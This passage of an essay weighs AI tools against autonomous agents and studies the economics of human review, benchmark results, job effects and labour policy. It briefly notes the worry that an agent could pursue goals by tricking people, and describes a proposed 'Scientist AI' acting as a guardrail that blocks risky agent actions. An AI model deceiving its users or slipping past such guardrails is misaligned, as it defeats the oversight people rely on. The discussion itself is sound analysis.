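The hope of discovery therefore gives laboratories a reason to want fast research and, in some fields, machines that run it. It gives them much less reason to care who makes a discovery first, since a cure found by a rival would work just as well. To care about being first, they must also expect large profits from it or fear what a rival would do with the lead.

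## Is a substitute worth more than a tool?

A machine that could do a clerk's whole job would be worth more to an insurer than a tool that made the clerk 10 per cent faster, but only if the insurer could let the machine work unsupervised. If a clerk still reads every claim before the machine pays it, the insurer keeps paying the clerk and may save very little. Writers on AI have debated since at least 2012 whether customers will want to drop that check, and there is now some evidence about how often they can safely do so.

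### From tools to agents

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the case for tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), his review of a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He complained that the institute assumed a very intelligent machine would act on its own. His counterexample was Google Maps, which planned routes far better than he could. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

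Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that work in two steps. Both first calculate which action would do best by some measure. A tool then explains the result to the user, while an agent carries out the action. He expected programmers to be able to separate the steps in almost any AI system, and so choose to write the tool version. He thought a tool with general intelligence could be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent, because it would have no goal that it could advance by tricking people.

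The same separation makes a tool easy to convert into an agent, since somebody only has to replace the second step. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post did this routinely, first writing a program that answered a question and then, once it answered reliably, giving it the power to act with as little human input as possible. The administrator needed long experience and made many errors before learning to do this without causing damage.

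Karnofsky had heard the objection that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore safety theory, so the world would need security measures to stop them. This was a fair answer to the institute, which worked on safety theory, but he did not deny that an agent would give its owner an advantage.

In 2016 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gave two reasons to expect AI agents to win out over AI tools. One is that customers want results, and advice is only a means to them. A driver, for example, would rather be driven than get excellent directions. The other is that having a person approve each step slows the work down.

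The other reason is that agents should learn better. An agent can choose which data to collect, which calculation to run next and when to stop, whereas a tool learns from whatever data its developers supply. Researchers who can stop an experiment as soon as the result is clear have a similar advantage, because they often need only a fraction of the usual sample. Gwern adds that an agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so it should never do worse than a tool.

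That last step assumes the agent has learned when not to act. The argument about learning also supports some kinds of freedom much more than others. A claims program with no authority to spend money could still look up the policy, ask the customer for a missing photograph and redo its calculation, then leave the payment to a clerk. It would get most of the benefit of choosing its own information.

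In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler doubted that anyone needed a general agent. He pointed out that people value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service requires every ability. Separate systems with limited tasks could provide these services, and other systems could develop new ones on request. He thought human oversight of design work added value, because designing something for people includes finding out what they want.

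Drexler accepted that speed would favour machine control in missile guidance and financial trading. But he expected leaders to keep control of long-term strategy, since a system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest several excellent options.

Drexler's services could still replace most workers. A service that could only settle claims would still take over the clerk's job, and Drexler wrote of "potentially thorough automation of human tasks". His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that customers need AGI, but it doesn't imply that they will keep their staff. He also thought somebody would probably build AGI unless others prevented it, because so many people wanted to. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he wrote that his model fitted reality quite well, although language models had turned out unlike anything he had anticipated. A single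 language model can now draft letters, write code and answer telephone calls, so the services are less separate than he described.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to stop a powerful tool from becoming an agent. One part of its "Scientist AI" would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. Developers would train the system towards a fixed objective that did not depend on the results of its interactions with the world. To keep a forecast from influencing an election, for example, users could ask what would happen in a world where the system did not exist.

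Scientists could use such a system to design experiments or to help build safer AI. It could also act as a guardrail for agents, estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking it if the risk was too high. Scientist AI is a research plan, so nobody yet knows what it would cost or how well it would compete with an agent. Proposing it as a guardrail also means accepting part of Gwern's argument, because a guardrail is needed only if people build agents anyway. In an insurer's claims department, the guardrail would do the human reviewer's work, so a tool designed for safety could replace the last person in the process.

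### The last tenth of the work

Amdahl's law, which helped explain why Anthropic's staff sped up more than the company did, also limits how fast a person and a machine can work together. If a clerk takes 60 minutes to process a claim and a machine can take over all but six of them, the claim still takes at least six minutes.

| Machine's speed on its nine-tenths of the work | Total time | Overall speed-up | Clerk's share of the time |
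|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the clerk's | 33 minutes | 1.8 times | 18% |
| 10 times | 11.4 minutes | 5.3 times | 53% |
| 100 times | 6.5 minutes | 9.2 times | 92% |
| Instant | 6 minutes | 10 times | 100% |

The whole job can never go more than ten times as fast while the clerk does a tenth of it, however fast the machine becomes. Gwern gives the more extreme example of a trading program in which a person accounts for half the delay. Speeding up the rest can never make the program more than twice as fast, and a rival without the person will beat it to every trade.

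The limit matters much less to a customer who mainly wants to save money. If the clerk earns $60,000 a year, automating nine-tenths of the work saves up to $54,000, and automating the last tenth saves at most $6,000 more. An insurer whose customers can wait six minutes already has most of the savings it wanted. One clerk can now do the work of ten, so the insurer has also removed most of its clerks, unless lower prices bring in far more business. Keeping a person involved in every decision therefore protects fewer jobs than it seems to.

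A person working with a machine may also stop improving the quality of the work. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the game to the program and picked among the moves it suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by the human partners' mistakes, including slips of the mouse. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. In less well-defined work, a person may have something to add for much longer, such as a clerk's knowledge of which garages inflate their bills.

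*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Working together improved results when the person was the better of the two and worsened them when the AI was. Kulveit and colleagues cite one exception, a study by Woelfle and colleagues in which people and AI together assessed the quality of systematic reviews with 89 to 96 per cent accuracy, better than either managed alone.

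### The price of dropping the check

Suppose a clerk's review of a claim costs $50, and the machine gets 2 per cent of claims wrong. If each error costs the insurer $1,000, unreviewed errors cost an average of $20 a claim, so the insurer saves $30 a claim by dropping the review. If each error costs $10,000, the average is $200, and dropping the review loses the insurer $150 a claim. The insurer breaks even when an error costs $2,500.

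This calculation assumes that the clerk catches every error. A clerk who caught only one in five would prevent $40 of the $200 loss, so the $50 review would cost more than it saved. A clerk could easily miss that many, because someone who sees forty-nine correct claims for every wrong one may stop looking carefully. Gwern compares such reviewers to drivers who follow satellite directions and lose the ability to find their own way.

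An insurer also counts only the costs it pays itself. Wrongly refusing a $10,000 claim hurts the customer, but it may cost the insurer nothing if the customer gives up. The insurer could then drop a review that was worth far more than $50 to the two of them combined. Regulators and courts can change this by making the insurer pay for its mistakes.

A fault in the software can also affect every claim until somebody notices. In 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern was not surprised, because a firm with enough people in the process to prevent such losses would have been too slow to make a profit.

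### What AI systems can do unaided

How often a machine needs checking depends on how good its work is, and tests of paid work give very different results. OpenAI released one called GDPval in September 2025. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts compared a model's answer with a professional's, without knowing which was which. At the launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported about 71 per cent for GPT-5.2.

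OpenAI sells some of the models it tests, so it has an interest in high scores. More importantly, the model gets everything it needs at the start of a GDPval task and is graded on a single answer. A lawyer also has to find out what the client wants and notice when a document is missing.

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and product design. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a median time of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200. The researchers left out projects that required physical work or direct contact with the client, which should make the test easier for a machine. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

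When the index came out, the best agent produced passing work on 2.5 per cent of projects. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 did so on 15.8 per cent, its Opus 4.8 on 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Agents had up to 24 hours per project and could use more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the first one's work and sent it back for changes. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores are probably out of date.

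The failures were sometimes easy to miss. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Fable 5's engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were not of professional quality.

The large gap between the two tests probably reflects the kind of work more than its length. Many of the freelance projects require design software that agents still use badly. The Center for AI Safety also found that success did not fall as projects got longer. Agents could finish some coding tasks that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe a piece of music.

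Trying a machine first can cost a client more than hiring a freelancer every time if the machine often fails. The average project in the index cost about $633, and the testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each. Suppose a client tries Fable 5 first, spends the whole $150, and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. If it succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects, the client pays an average of $683 per project, which is $50 more than hiring a freelancer every time. Fable 5 would have to succeed on 24 per cent of projects for the client to break even. With Opus 4.8, which had a budget of $50, the client already breaks even, but only if checking its work costs nothing.

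Checking the agents' work is also expensive. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall success rate for older models matched the rate people gave them. The judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 per cent. A client who relied on it would have accepted almost two bad projects for every good one. The judge has to open the files in professional software and inspect them, a skill the agents lack.

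Even a much higher score would not show that AI could replace a freelancer completely. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and noted that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect progress on such tests to make AI more useful, but would not treat high scores as proof that it could do all the work of a digital profession.

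### How customers use AI and what they gain

Anthropic's Economic Index classifies uses of Claude as automation or augmentation. Kulveit and colleagues report that augmentation made up 52 per cent in the 2026 edition, up from 47 per cent in 2025. Automation is much more common in programmatic use, in which a company's own software sends requests to the model. In the September 2025 edition, it made up 77 per cent of programmatic use, compared with about half of people's chats.

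Programmatic use is better evidence of what businesses build, but the difference partly reflects how people reach the model. People can collaborate with the model in a conversation, but not through a program that sends it a thousand documents overnight. The index also counts repeatedly pasting error messages back to Claude as automation, even though the programmer is still involved. An automated request may also be one small step in a job that a person directs.

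Companies are buying more agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, reported that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling them up, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. The economist Nick Bloom, quoted by Upwork (2026), an online marketplace for freelancers, described a similar result from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives. Most of their firms had seen little measurable impact.

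Both results weigh against the idea that substitutes are already worth much more than tools. Cutting the payroll should raise profits fairly quickly, while the benefits of a tool that helps people write better reports might never appear in the accounts. But a company may spend a year or two reorganising before a new system pays for itself. McKinsey's 37 per cent is also a share of companies, not a measure of how much each gained, so the gains could have grown while the share stayed the same.

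Programming shows more clearly how a gain in work can shrink before it becomes profit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Amdahl's law could explain the gap between coding and releases. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast but release software only 1.3 times as often, coding would be a little over a third of the work of producing a release. Testing, reviewing and deciding what to build would make up the rest. Demand could be a further limit, since the lack of a matching rise in downloads suggests that people may not want the extra software.

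*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2026) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that did not. The adopters produced much more code at first, but the increase soon faded. Their code also became more complicated and triggered more warnings from automatic checks, and both changes lasted. Measuring only the first month would have greatly overestimated the tool's worth.

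Freelance markets show what customers still pay people to do. Upwork reports that new contracts for creative work with generative AI rose by 90 per cent in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13 per cent. Total pay for this work therefore rose by about 65 per cent. Freelancers who did more complex work with AI earned 45 per cent more than the year before. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, found that projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours.

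Upwork and OpenAI both profit if AI makes freelancers more valuable, so they may have chosen flattering figures. Studying projects that involve AI also leaves out customers who no longer post projects at all, such as a shop owner who once paid a freelancer to write product descriptions and now asks ChatGPT.

### The dispute over jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found no general loss of jobs, but employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. An earlier version of the study, from 2025, used payroll records covering millions of workers and found that the fall in young workers' employment was concentrated in jobs where people mostly used AI to automate tasks. Employment held up better where people used AI to augment their work.

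One would expect this pattern if AI can do a beginner's tasks but still needs someone experienced to check its work. The same system would then substitute for junior clerks and complement senior ones. Employers can also stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, so the effect could appear among young people long before companies announce many layoffs.

Other researchers doubt that AI is responsible. Wu reports no effect distinguishable from zero. This result alone does not rule out the gap among young workers, because a study can miss an effect that is small or limited to one group.

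The remote-work explanation is more specific. Jobs exposed to AI are mostly done at a computer, so people can do many of them from home. Beginners learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, and an employer whose staff work from home may decide training a beginner is no longer worth the effort. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, found that software engineers received more feedback on their code when they worked in the same building as their teammates, and junior engineers benefited most.

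Remote work could therefore have reduced the hiring of young people even without AI. In 2025, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors left out jobs that people could do from home and still found the gap. Remote work is thus unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it may explain part of it in jobs such as programming. Interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic also affected technology companies around the same time.

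Employers' explanations for job cuts do not settle the matter. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which companies attributed more than 100,000 American job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. That is a small share of all job cuts, since American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in a typical month. Some companies may blame AI because it sounds better to investors than falling sales, while others may avoid mentioning it because customers and staff would object.

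### When each form pays

A substitute is the better choice when the customer can say exactly what result is needed and can either check it easily or tolerate occasional mistakes. It is worth much more when a delay of a few minutes ruins the work, as in trading. A tool is better when mistakes do serious damage and the person using it catches most of them, or when that person knows things nobody has written down. A tool is also better for customers who discover what they want only by seeing a draft.

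Many employers have both kinds of work and need not use one system for everything. Suppose the insurer with the 2 per cent error rate handles 1,000 claims. An error would cost $1,000 on each of 900 claims and $10,000 on each of the other 100, and a clerk who reviews a claim catches any error.

| Arrangement | Cost of reviews | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | $38,000 | $38,000 |
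| Review everything | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Review only the 100 expensive claims | $5,000 | $18,000 | $23,000 |

The mixed arrangement is by far the cheapest. It uses the machine as a substitute on nine claims in ten and as a tool on the tenth, so people review only a tenth of the claims. If the error rate fell to 0.4 per cent, errors would cost an average of $40 per expensive claim, and the insurer would save money by dropping the remaining reviews, which cost $50 each.

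The developer has more reason than the insurer to favor a substitute. It can charge for far more work with a system that settles 900 claims unaided than with a tool that helps people settle the remaining 100. Developers can therefore have good reason to concentrate on substitutes even when their customers still need people for the hardest decisions.

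## Can the direction be changed?

A developer that earns more from substitutes will keep building them unless something changes its customers' costs, the law or what its engineers are willing to work on. Governments have changed all three in other industries. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, have made the fullest case that nobody can do the same with AI.

### The argument that full automation is inevitable

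*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, which still reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

They start from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. People had to learn to grind lenses before anyone could build a telescope. Nobody designed this order, so they think people discover technologies more than choose them.

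Their main evidence is that separate inventors often make the same thing at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Barnett and his co-authors think language models fit the pattern. They estimate from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that there was first enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 in about 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

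Whole civilisations have converged too. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when they met in 1519, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

The next premise is that societies cannot give up a technology for long if it offers a large, quick advantage that nothing else provides. The United States could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas also make electricity. Several countries built nuclear weapons because no other weapon was nearly as powerful. When Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, smugglers took the designs abroad. American attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s failed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

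Finally, Barnett and colleagues argue that machines that replace workers offer such an advantage. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean a room, but the person still has to be there. A thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody present. The three founders expect AI to assist people at first, while its abilities are limited, and full substitutes to win in the long run. They therefore call choosing between agents and tools a "false choice". They say the only real decision is whether to hasten full automation or wait for somebody else to do it.

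### What simultaneous invention shows

Simultaneous invention shows that individual inventors are often replaceable. If Hall had chosen another career, the world would still have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. An engineer who turns down a job at Mechanize may change little for the same reason.

But the same evidence suggests that governments can influence what people invent. Hall and Héroult found the same method because they faced the same conditions: a valuable metal, no cheap way to extract it, and new generators that made electricity affordable. If such conditions lead to inventions, changing them should change what people invent. Governments already shape some of the economic incentives that Barnett and his co-authors call "unavoidable", since legislatures set payroll taxes and minimum wages, and governments pay for much of what schools, hospitals and armies buy.

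*Technocalvinism*, by Luke Drago, compares the founders' view to John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which wants to build AI for individual workers, so he has a commercial interest in the alternative, just as Mechanize has one in automation.

One of Drago's counter-examples comes from Mesoamerica, which Barnett and his co-authors use as evidence for convergence. People there put wheels on toys but did not build carts. The Maya did not use wheeled transport even on their raised roads, one of which was more than sixty miles long. Some historians blame the lack of suitable animals, but Drago points out that a wheelbarrow does not need an animal. He concludes that either societies can choose which technologies to develop, or the best technology for a problem does not always get built.

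But the Aztecs' unused wheel is a poor guide to AI, because they had no rivals with carts. If one insurer refuses to automate, its competitors may still do so, and countries watch one another's AI industries closely. Isolated societies could do without useful inventions, but trade and war no longer allow that.

Drago also complains that the inevitability argument can never be proven wrong. If a technology has not appeared, the argument's defenders can say that it will appear later or that it was not useful enough. This is a fair objection to any prediction without a date. The argument about cleaning rooms is easier to test, because we can see whether companies with robots undercut companies whose cleaners have better tools.

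He adds that Mechanize ends its essay by recruiting, which people who believed their own predictions of inevitability would not need to do. But something inevitable can still arrive sooner if more people work on it. The recruiting does show that Mechanize thinks the date can be changed, so the company has to explain why an earlier one would be better.

Mechanize's founders promise cures, longer lives and great wealth. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett guessed that wages had about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. Mechanize expects people to live on investments, welfare and charity instead of wages. If that depends on governments setting up good institutions first, automating later might be safer.

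### Cloning, germs and warheads

Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like a real exception. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. A cloned physicist would indeed need more than twenty years to grow up, and would have the original's genes but not their education.

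That explains why cloning was easy to forgo, but it also implies that a society can hold back a feasible technology for a generation. If governments could delay full automation for thirty years, every clerk who is now over thirty-five could reach retirement age before it arrived. Drago and other critics would count that as a success even if full automation eventually followed.

Biological weapons are a harder test, because rival states had reasons to want them. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972. The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it, then secretly ran a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Even so, most countries have never built biological weapons, and they have not become standard military weapons.

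Part of the reason is that germs are slow, can infect the attacker's own side, and offer little to a state that already has nuclear weapons. This supports Mechanize's claim that people give up technologies when they have something as good or better. It also suggests that AI would be harder to restrict, because businesses could use it every day, for example as a clerk at an insurer.

Governments failed to prevent the invention of nuclear weapons, but they have still limited who owns them, how many exist and how they are used. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could have built them. The world's stock has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. This history supports the founders' argument less well than they suggest when they use nuclear weapons as an example.

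### Paying for an alternative

Governments can also make restraint easier by subsidising an alternative. Drago gives the example of renewable energy, which for a long time could not compete with coal and oil. Governments subsidised it, and it became competitive as companies built more of it. Renewables now generate about a third of the world's electricity and make up nearly half of its generating capacity. Drago says they supply close to half of electricity, which is too high for the world as a whole.

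The mechanism is a learning curve. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20 per cent each time the total number ever made has doubled. At that rate, a technology that starts out three times as expensive as its rival needs about five doublings to catch up, because 0.8<sup>5</sup> is about 0.33, and five doublings mean 32 times as much total production. Private companies may not be willing to lose money for that long, but a government can pay the difference until the technology is cheap enough.

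This weakens the premise about substitutes. Barnett and his co-authors treat the existence of a good alternative as something a society has to accept, but solar power became a good alternative partly because governments decided to make it one.

Subsidies may be less effective at steering AI towards helping workers than at steering energy from coal to solar. Solar panels and coal plants have almost no parts in common, but a tool that helps a clerk draft letters and an agent that handles claims without a clerk can run on the same language model. A subsidy that improved the model would help both. To change the direction, the money would have to go to things only the clerk's tool needs, such as ways to show its working, records of unusual cases, and trials with clerks.

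Drago hopes customers will supply some of the money. He expects workers to pay for tools that help them keep up as companies automate, and he thinks developers can improve a product faster with millions of individual users than with a few large companies. But he accepts that workers who have lost their wages cannot buy much, so he wants to build these tools while most people still have an income.

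### The same invention by a different route

Jan Kulveit, who also proposed testing people and machines together, thinks the founders treat humanity's current poor coordination as permanent. He sees a trend towards people acting on shared intentions, and says a civilisation that could do so would be able to choose among technologies. He expects a race between people who build the means to coordinate and people who make human labour worthless.

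The 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer is some evidence for Kulveit's view. But chemical companies could develop replacements, so the agreement was much easier to keep than one requiring countries to give up a source of rapid growth would be. Kulveit's trend would have to continue much further before it could stop a technology as profitable as Mechanize expects full automation to be.

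A more modest reply is that full automation will come, but that this leaves a lot undecided. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technological determinist, compares automation to the end of the British Empire. Britain was too small to govern distant colonies forever, so America, Canada, Australia and India would all have become independent eventually. But America fought a war, Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, and India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

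Two countries could have machine clerks by 2045 and still be very different places to live. In one, insurers might have copied their clerks' knowledge into software without paying for it, then dismissed them. In the other, clerks might have sold that knowledge for a share of the profits, and regulators might have made insurers prove that the software was reliable before using it to refuse claims. The countries would differ in the order of events, the form of the technology and who owned it, even if the final machine was the same.

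The essay acknowledges that delay can do harm. It predicts that resistance to self-driving cars will lead to deaths, and it expresses doubt that the United States should stop developing AI on its own. It argues, against Mechanize, that anyone who wants to speed up AI development should defend the extra risk instead of claiming that the development is inevitable.

### Do wages change what people invent?

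Economists have long argued that expensive labour encourages inventors to develop labour-saving technology. *Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) tested this using patents for machinery, such as machine tools and textile machines.

To identify automation patents, they first searched the text of European patents for words such as "robot", "numerical control" and "labour", then found the technical categories in which those words were most common. In their stricter version, they counted only the top 5 per cent of categories as automation. They could then use the categories to classify patents from anywhere in the world, even without reading the text.

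Next they estimated the wages that each inventing company's customers paid. Companies usually patent a machine in the countries where they hope to sell it, so the economists used each company's earlier patents to estimate each country's share of its market. Suppose half of a machine maker's market is in Germany. If pay for low-skilled workers rises by 10 per cent only there, the average wage its customers pay those workers rises by about 5 per cent.

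The main analysis covered 3,236 companies and 41 countries between 1997 and 2011. A 1 per cent rise in the wages of customers' low-skilled workers led to 2 to 5 per cent more automation patents about two years later. For the company in the example, a 5 per cent rise would mean roughly 10 to 28 per cent more of these patents.

A booming economy could raise both wages and patents, so the economists compared companies from the same country in the same year that sold to different foreign markets. If customers were simply buying more machines, the same companies' other machinery patents should also have risen, but they showed no clear response to wages. When the economists randomly swapped the countries' wage histories 4,000 times, the effect disappeared on average.

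Germany's Hartz reforms, introduced between 2003 and 2005, gave similar results. Economists credit the reforms with increasing the supply of labour and reducing its cost. Afterwards, foreign companies that depended more on the German market produced fewer automation patents than other foreign companies.

Small changes can also lead to larger ones, because inventors learn from one another. Hémous and colleagues simulated a permanent 10 per cent fall in the pay of high-skilled workers relative to low-skilled ones. Automation's share of machinery patents rose by an average of 4.3 percentage points, and more than half of the increase came from companies building on earlier inventions. A policy that changes what people invent for a few years could therefore influence what they invent long afterwards.

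None of this shows that wages have the same effect on AI. In the study, higher pay for high-skilled workers reduced automation, probably because factories need skilled people to run and maintain advanced machines. Language models can do some of the skilled work, so expensive lawyers and programmers could well encourage automation instead. The University of Zurich's press release on the study, *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, says the researchers want this question studied further.

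According to Hémous and his co-authors, Philippe Aghion and colleagues used a similar method to study carmakers and found that higher fuel prices led them to patent more clean technology and less dirty technology. A fuel tax can therefore change the kind of technology carmakers invent, not just the amount.

### When American farms lost their Mexican workers

Policies that change labour costs do not always help the workers they are meant to help. The bracero programme let Mexican labourers work seasonally on American farms until the end of 1964. The government ended it, excluding almost half a million people, to raise the wages and employment of American farm workers.

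Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states by how much they had relied on braceros. If farmers had kept using the same methods, wages should have risen most in the states that lost the most workers. The economists ruled out a wage rise as large as that theory predicted, and could not distinguish the actual effect on wages or employment from zero.

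Clemens and colleagues found that farmers had instead adopted technology that needed less labour and switched to different crops. In California, for example, mechanical harvesters took over tomato picking within a few years. University researchers had already developed the harvester, so at first the policy mainly changed which machines farmers bought. A study by Shmuel San, which Hémous and his co-authors cite, found that losing Mexican farm workers also led to relatively more innovation for crops that needed a lot of labour.

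The government had unintentionally steered technology in the direction that helped farm workers least. Trying to protect jobs from AI by making workers scarcer or more expensive could also encourage automation. For example, a higher minimum wage for claims clerks might raise their pay now but give developers more reason to replace them later.

The evidence from patents and farms is still compatible with Mechanize's argument. It shows that prices affect how soon and how often people invent labour-saving machines, but not that prices can permanently prevent the invention of a very profitable one. For example, a 5 per cent change in wages will not save a clerk's job if a machine that does the same work costs a tenth as much.

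### Nine policies and the motives they would reach

Acemoglu and colleagues end their 2026 paper on pro-worker AI with nine directions for American policy. Each would affect only some of the reasons for building substitutes.

| Policy | Motive it would affect | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage helpful AI in health care and education | Developers' wish for revenue, by creating a large market for tools | Hospitals' and schools' own wish to save on pay |
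| Build AI expertise in government | None directly, but officials need it for the other policies | All the motives, until officials use the expertise |
| Fund research on people working with AI | Scientific ambition | Companies' need for large revenues |
| Hold competitions for the best products | Scientific ambition and the wish for revenue | Buyers' preferences once the prize money runs out |
| Tax labour and machines more equally | Skewed incentives | Savings from machines that are far cheaper than people |
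| Enforce competition law | Leading companies' habit of building automation | Customers' demand for lower costs |
| Give workers a say | Employers' wish for control | Sales to employers whose workers have no say |
| Give workers rights over their expertise | Control, and the use of cheap records to train replacements | Jobs that models can learn in other ways |
| Loosen professional licensing | Professionals' high pay, which makes them worth replacing | The wish to replace cheaper workers |

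The government has the most influence in health care and education, because it already pays for so much of both. Americans spent $4.9 trillion on health care in 2023, and public insurance programmes paid 43 per cent of it. Public money accounts for 92 per cent of spending on schools. A 2009 law provided payments to hospitals that adopted electronic records and penalties for those that refused. The share of hospitals using them then rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all in less than a decade.

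That example shows that public money can spread a technology quickly, but not that governments can use it to pick technologies that make workers more valuable. A hospital that receives a fixed payment for each patient would still gain by using fewer nurses. The three economists suggest setting public insurance rates to support nurse practitioners who use AI tools, which would at least give hospitals a reason to keep them.

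Research grants have less influence. The federal government spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, while Anthropic alone has committed to spending $70 billion on computing in the next twelve months. Industry hired nearly 70 per cent of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Grants could still matter for questions that companies neglect, such as how to design a system that helps its users learn.

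Equal taxes would affect buyers directly. If the result for machinery also held for AI, a tax cut that made low-skilled labour 5 per cent cheaper would reduce automation inventions by about 10 to 23 per cent. That is a large effect for a modest policy, but applying the result to AI is a big assumption, because high-skilled wages had a very different effect in the same study.

Competition law could let start-ups sell tools without depending on a few large AI companies. It could also add competitors to the race for more powerful systems, and in the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, more competitors usually make a disaster more likely.

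Three of the policies concern power at work. Unions could bargain over how employers introduce AI, and new safety rules could limit untested systems and intrusive monitoring. If workers had rights over their expertise, an insurer that wanted to record a clerk's work to train her replacement would have to pay her or do without the recording. Looser licensing would let nurses and paralegals do more with AI tools. It would also lower the pay of some doctors and lawyers, which would reduce the incentive to automate their work.

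None of the nine policies addresses the military motive or the race to automate research. A general who needs a drone to keep flying when an enemy jams its radio will not change the order because of payroll tax, and a laboratory that expects its models to build better models is not trying to save on wages. At most, the policies would change how much money and talent those projects receive.

In *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, takes up Gans's objection that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will help workers. It points out that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. The example is less reassuring today, because the number of American tellers has fallen sharply since about 2010 as customers have moved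 to banking on their phones.

The objection is stronger against some of the nine policies than against others. An official who awards a grant or judges a competition has to guess which product will help workers. Equal taxes and looser licensing don't require that guess, because buyers still choose the technology.

### A slower pace or a different kind

Efforts in 2026 concerning the pace and safety of AI development included the July open letter "Pacing the Frontier", a September essay in which Dario Amodei urged a slower pace, and a White House accord with AI companies.

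METR's findings at Anthropic show how much acceleration a voluntary slowdown would have to reverse. Most of it came before Amodei's essay, so it does not show that he broke his word.

Slowing AI down would not by itself make it more helpful to workers. Suppose a laboratory spends $80 million on agents that replace people and $20 million on tools that assist them. Halving both budgets would slow its progress but leave the direction the same, whereas spending $50 million on each would change the direction without reducing total spending.

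People who want to change the kind of AI being built often do not want to slow its development, and vice versa. Acemoglu and his co-authors want a different kind of AI but do not ask for less of it. Amodei wants a slower pace, but his company still sells agents. Mechanize rejects both changes.

A slower pace could still help people who want a different kind of AI, because it would give legislators time to act before employers reorganise around machines. It would also delay useful tools.

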